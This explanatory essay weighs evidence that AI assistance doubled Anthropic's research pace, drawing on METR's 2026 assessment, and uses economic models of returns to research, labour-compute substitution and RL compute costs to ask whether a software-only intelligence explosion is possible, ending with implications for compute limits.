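In the most detailed outside study of a single company, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees for about eleven weeks from mid-August 2026. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR did not think that growth in training compute explained the speedup, and credited much of it to help from AI. Tenobrus, who Mowshowitz says is at METR, later wrote that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from using more of it.

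Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to put it together. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

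The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic's acceleration could be the effect of large-scale RL, arriving later than it did at OpenAI. The ECI scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, which made the overall record speed up. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, when its scores also began to rise about twice as fast. Two companies have therefore each sped up once, at different times, rather than the record as a whole speeding up twice. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, when such agents were still poor, so nostalgebraist sees no reason to assume that they caused a very similar one at Anthropic.

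Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025 broadly fit this pattern. The next table gives the average gain in ECI points per year between pairs of models.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Up to mid-2024 | 4.5 (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o) | 11.4 (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Mid-2024 to August 2025 | 17.5 (GPT-4o to GPT-5) | 12.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.1) |
| August to late 2025 | 5.9 (GPT-5 to GPT-5.2) | 20.0 (Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.5) |

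OpenAI's rate rose sharply in mid-2024 while Anthropic's hardly changed, and Anthropic's rose in late 2025. The last row covers only about four months, and each score could be off by two or three points either way, so the two rates in that row could easily be noise.

Anthropic had already gained a lot from reasoning well before late 2025, which counts against nostalgebraist's explanation. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points higher than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's scores then rose by only about 2 points until August. The explanation can be right only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fairly little RL and the large increase in RL compute came later. That is plausible, since RL spending was still generally small in June 2025, according to SemiAnalysis.

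Kaplan's figure for total compute doesn't rule this out either, since RL compute could have grown a hundredfold within a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. METR's finding that training compute did not grow enough to explain the doubling is stronger evidence if METR looked at RL compute separately than if it looked only at totals. The explanations can also overlap. Coding agents may have helped Anthropic build the training environments and software that made larger RL runs possible, in which case AI assistance and RL compute would both have contributed to the same gain.

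A third possibility is that Anthropic moved to a larger model. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's scores on AECI, a version of the index for Anthropic's models. The recent trend on that chart is 29 points a year. If Anthropic's largest models are considered separately, the data fits a jump when the Mythos family arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump with a smaller change in slope fits well. Mythos is larger than the earlier Opus family, and a larger model normally takes more compute to train and run, so part of what looks like a doubling in the pace of research could come from a single increase in scale. The chart has few points, and dprkay had to guess which of its unnamed models belonged to Mythos.

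These explanations predict different trends. If the speed-up came from RL compute catching up with pretraining compute, it should fade as RL takes up most of the budget and becomes harder to multiply. If it came from a larger model, scores should jump once and then improve at about the same rate as before. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, and other companies with equally good coding agents should speed up too. When nostalgebraist commented, OpenAI's capability scores had not shown another break in trend, although its pretraining loss had begun to fall much faster.

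Google DeepMind's experience also suggests that heavy use of AI in research doesn't by itself speed it up. In October 2026 the company reported no significant acceleration in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. By late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the latest gains.

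## Whether compute-hungry post-training rules out a software-only intelligence explosion

Developers kept buying chips as AI began to speed up their research. A software-only intelligence explosion would require research to keep accelerating after the supply of chips stopped growing. RL needs a lot of compute, which is a reason to doubt that it could. The strength of that reason depends on what automated researchers could achieve with the chips they already had.

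### The returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought that a software-only intelligence explosion is possible once AI systems can do all the work of AI research.

The strength of the loop between better software and faster research depends on the returns to software research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once:

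efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

If r is 2, doubling all the research done so far makes software four times as efficient.

Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency. Each time efficiency doubles, there are twice as many researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

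2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 1 | the same | 30 months |
| 0.84 | 14% longer | 58 months |

Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Even with r below 1, software in this example becomes 1,000 times more efficient in under five years.

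*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It assumes that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, so r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1, exactly at the threshold. According to the Epoch AI primer, published estimates fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. Eth and Davidson pointed out that these estimates also assume threefold software progress, which may be too low. Anson Ho's best guess in the primer is tenfold, which would raise r to ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1.

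### How costly post-training could weaken the loop

The poor returns to RL compute suggest an argument that the loop would fade:

1. Recent gains in capability have come largely from post-training.
2. Those gains need compute that grows by orders of magnitude.
3. In a software-only explosion, the hardware is fixed.
4. No compute-saving discoveries make up for the missing compute.

If all this is true, estimates of r from historical data are too high. Compute grew at the same time as research effort, so the usual estimates count gains that partly came from compute as gains from research.

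An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose measured software progress is tenfold a year, training compute grows fourfold a year, and efficiency gains scale with the square root of compute. Growing compute then accounts for a factor of √4 = 2, and research for the other factor of 5. If the usual method gave an r of 1.2, the corrected value is

1.2 × (ln 5 ÷ ln 10) = 0.84

With this correction, the loop fades instead of accelerating. In this example, any exponent above about 0.28 would have the same effect. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.4, but nobody has measured the exponent for RL.

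The result also depends on how fast software has really improved. The next table applies the same twofold correction to three published rates, assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Measured software progress per year | r by the usual method | r after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.5 |

If software improves tenfold a year, r stays well above 1 even after the correction. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year, the corrected r for tenfold progress would be exactly 1.

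### Whether better training tasks need much compute

The premise that recent gains came largely from post-training fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again. This faster fall does little to support a software-only explosion if it also depended on larger training runs.

The premise that post-training gains need enormous amounts of compute is easier to challenge. OpenAI's charts show the effect of increasing compute, but not of improving the tasks a model practises on. Epoch AI's primer raises the possibility that better RL environments alone could drive an intelligence explosion, though Ho doesn't know how far this could go. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but that AI systems might be able to keep producing better post-training data.

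Writing a task can take much less compute than training on it. Generating a million tokens to write and check one task takes about 2 million N FLOP for a model with N parameters. Training a model of the same size on a single group of 16 rollouts takes about 1.3 million N FLOP if each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, and 128 million N FLOP if each is a million tokens long. For long agent tasks, a laboratory could therefore put a lot of work into each task and still use most of its compute on rollouts. If better tasks double what a model learns per rollout, the laboratory gets twice the benefit from nearly the same compute.

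But the laboratory also has to find out which tasks are better, and that usually means training models on them. Ho notes that improvements in data could depend on scale. Forethought suggests that RL matters mainly because models apply what they learn to tasks unlike those they trained on, but knows of no clear public method for measuring how well they do so. Automated researchers might produce thousands of environments that raise scores on similar tasks and do little for anything else.

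Even such narrow progress could sustain the feedback loop for a while. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that AI research needs from the broader ones that the economy needs. If RL makes models better at writing fast code and designing experiments, research can speed up even if the models improve little at medicine or management. The speedup would stall if AI research also needed judgement that models don't learn from automatically checked tasks.

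### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, which may be very large, can still make its training runs bigger by diverting compute from experiments or by training for longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments used the other 90%. On those figures, OpenAI could have made its final runs ten times larger without buying more chips, but only by cancelling every experiment. Training for a year instead of three months uses four times as many FLOP on the same chips, but delays the result by nine months.

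Taking chips from inference reduces the number of AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, that number is

AI researchers = software efficiency × inference compute ÷ compute needed per researcher

Suppose a laboratory runs 300,000 automated researchers and moves two-thirds of their chips to RL. The remaining chips can run 100,000 researchers. If the RL also teaches them to reason for three times as long, the laboratory can run only about 33,000. Efficiency would have to improve ninefold to restore the original number.

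A laboratory may still gain from running fewer but better AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from a 2023 review, that one extra ECI point is as useful as running 16% to 35% more copies of a model. A laboratory that runs two-thirds fewer copies would break even if the remaining ones improve by about 4 to 7 ECI points. OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and scored 5 points higher, which is within that range. The trade could therefore help or hurt, and the estimate relies on a review that predates reasoning models.

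These changes are also limited. A laboratory can move its experiment chips to training only once, and each further tenfold increase in RL would need another source of compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the limit with an extreme case in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A further does nothing until T grows. If capability worked this way, automated researchers would cause a burst of progress as they found all the algorithmic improvements that existing chips could use, and then progress would stop.

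The size of that burst would depend on when it began. Forethought argues that larger training runs may allow new kinds of improvement, so an explosion that began with runs of 10³² FLOP might have many more discoveries available than one that began at 10²⁷. On this view, scale-dependence makes an explosion less likely now but could make one more likely later.

### Cheaper RL as software progress

The hardest premise to defend is that no compute-saving discoveries make up for the missing compute. Speculative decoding, skipping questions the model learns nothing from, and giving feedback on each token all let the same chips do more RL. These are software improvements that automated researchers could work on directly. If such methods cut the compute needed for a given RL gain tenfold every year, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would benefit as much as one that kept the old methods and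 multiplied its chips by ten every year.

This premise amounts to claiming that r is below 1 when compute is fixed, so the argument from compute-intensive post-training can't show by itself that the loop would fade. It does explain why estimates of r from a period of growing compute could be too high, but someone would still have to measure how quickly research alone can reduce the compute required for RL.

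Some savings have natural limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if software uses a chip at 50% of its potential, better software can at most double its output. Progress can also stall if AI improves only one part of a process. Suppose training has two parts whose compute costs add up, and total efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each part:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ are both 2, A is 1. If AI makes the second part ten times more efficient and leaves the first unchanged, A rises to 1.8. Even an infinitely efficient second part would raise A only to 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making inference faster, and less in designing new architectures. The compute RL needs could therefore fall sharply for a year or two and then barely fall further.

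### Whether researchers can replace experiments

In the model so far, research effort consists only of labour, but experiments also need compute. How much a compute shortage would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute.

If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so researchers who are short of compute can make up for it by designing better experiments and choosing them more carefully. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, so adding researchers helps less and less, and the fixed supply of compute caps the pace of progress.

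Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they measured how strongly the companies responded by using more research compute per employee:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The result was σ = 2.58. By this estimate, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute led to about 2.6% more compute per employee, so labor and compute are strong substitutes.

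However, experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried replacing research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. They then estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

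The two estimates have opposite implications for an explosion:

- If σ is above 1, an explosion needs r above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, it needs r multiplied by labour's share of research to be above 1. If labour's share is one-third, r has to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers alone could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

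The data can't settle which estimate is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year implies a ratio 27 times higher. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. This is a particular problem for the second version, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

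In the past, each new generation of models needed larger experiments. If a fixed stock of chips stopped training runs from growing, near-frontier experiments would stop needing more compute, and a laboratory could run the same number each year. That number would still limit progress if σ is near zero, but the limit would be less severe than if models kept growing.

### How fast research could go

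In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson responds to critics who take values of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7. The standard formula for combining two inputs then gives the pace of research:

pace = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ, so a σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. The formula assumes that labour and compute have equal weight. The table holds compute fixed and gives the pace relative to today's.

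| ρ | 10 times more labour | 1,000 times more | 100,000 times more | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the manufacturing figure applied, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than sixfold. Davidson finds this implausible because the researchers could optimize every part of the software, run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early, while washing-machine factories have no comparable ways to save resources.

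Davidson also doubts that the formula applies over such a wide range. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would increase labour by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies learn to reorganize their work around the input they have most of. Automated researchers might reorganize theirs within days or weeks.

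The data from other industries also comes from cases where they added workers, so it doesn't show what happens when workers get smarter or think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. That is above the ceiling of 5.7 in the table. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that talent can save a lot of compute.

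Davidson also replies that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A critic could respond that only experiments close to frontier scale matter. Davidson points out that the world can run fewer of these than it could a decade ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

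This is good evidence that laboratories don't need a growing number of near-frontier experiments, but it doesn't show that small experiments can find every improvement. For example, short tests would probably have led researchers to reject the larger batches in Khatri and colleagues' RL runs. The reply Davidson treats as roughly the most important is that there are several routes to better AI, and researchers need only one that avoids compute-heavy experiments. Such a route might be better data, or tools that help a model use what it already knows. But a laboratory that has to avoid compute-heavy routes may have to give up some of the most productive ones.

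Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute has little effect on the early stages of an explosion. With 10 times more labour, the pace is about the same at ρ = −0.2 as at ρ = 0, but with 100,000 times more labour, it is 16 times slower at ρ = −0.2.

### What Anthropic's speed-up adds

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled is the first substantial evidence from a laboratory where AI does much of the research. In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, the loop has three stages, and the evidence affects each differently:

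- **Better models supply more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
- **More labour produces more research progress, even if compute doesn't keep pace.** A speed-up of about twofold rules out the strongest bottleneck views, in which faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute growth speeds up too. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.
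- **More research effort makes models more capable.** Davidson thinks this link is slightly stronger than he had believed, partly because RL made progress easier.

Under the formula for the pace of research, a twofold speed-up can't settle the matter. At ρ = −1, no amount of labour could quite produce it. At ρ = 0, it takes 4 times more labour, at −0.2 about 4.5 times, and at −0.4 about 5.2 times. Nobody can measure research labour accurately enough to distinguish the last three cases, although the maximum speed-up that more labour could produce differs enormously between them.

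The part of the update that comes from RL needs more caution. If RL made progress easier because developers could multiply a small amount of RL compute by a hundred, progress wouldn't stay as easy with a fixed supply of chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI would have to help researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software would need to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes ever more help. Cotra roughly guesses that tenfold help would be needed by November 2026. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelvefold, but people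 often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

Davidson's conclusion about bottlenecks assumes that growth in compute didn't also accelerate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges this. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

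labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling both inputs doubles the pace, while labour alone would have to grow 3.5-fold to do the same. Allowing for growth in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. This is consistent with METR's finding that training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, since compute for experiments is separate. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence of what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

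The size of the speed-up is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when it included models from other laboratories. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is only mild evidence against an early compute bottleneck, because Anthropic can keep adding chips during that year.

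A speed-up also doesn't show that r is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how improvements carry over from one generation of AI to the next. In this model, a rise in baseline research productivity can speed up progress without making the loop self-amplifying. The loop can also become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues try to test the loop more directly. Assuming that r = 1 and that the past relation between compute and ECI scores holds, they calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from a recent model. Spread over 16 points, that speed-up is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because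 the engineers may have overestimated the speed-up and because faster engineering speeds up only part of research.

This result depends heavily on r. At tenfold software progress, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. Removing a twofold contribution from growing compute, the correction that also decides whether the simple loop accelerates, lowers r to 1.5 and raises the threshold to about 10.5%, so 9% would fall just short.

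### How likely an explosion remains

Ho weighs two errors in earlier estimates of r. They assumed that software improves more slowly than it probably does, which understates the chance of an explosion, but they also ignored the contribution of growing training compute, which overstates it. After examining the evidence, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, but doesn't think the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule it out.

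Ho's and Davidson's numerical forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Ho gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software progress in one year, which is a demanding definition of a software-only intelligence explosion. Davidson's 2025 estimate for a similar outcome without new hardware was 10% to 40%. Davidson expects research to become two to three times faster after full automation even if it doesn't keep accelerating.

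In a July note, Whitfill and Cunningham (METR, 2026) listed possible bottlenecks in data, training compute, inference compute and experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The amount of compute RL needs makes such an acceleration less likely, mainly because it is a reason to lower the estimate of r. It could rule one out only if training tasks and RL methods also no longer improved quickly at fixed compute, but so far they have kept improving.

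### What this means for limits on compute

If most gains need larger training runs, limiting the size of those runs would work well. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP. If software progress were threefold a year, a model trained at the cap five years from now would be as capable as one trained today with 243 times more compute. If half of that progress, counted in doublings, depends on growing compute, the multiple falls to about 16. Governments would then have less need to restrict research on algorithms, which is the most controversial part of such proposals. A policy that restricted algorithms but let training runs grow would probably fail, because larger runs would make good algorithms easier to notice. The cap would have to cover RL as well as pretraining, or developers could move their compute from one to the other.

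If experiments are the main bottleneck, a laboratory under a cap on individual training runs could still use all its remaining chips for research. A limit on total research compute would slow research more, and Tadepalli's analysis supports restrictions of this kind. If automated researchers can make rapid progress with fixed compute, neither limit would slow progress for long. Governments would then have to limit the automated research itself, or use compute limits only to gain time.
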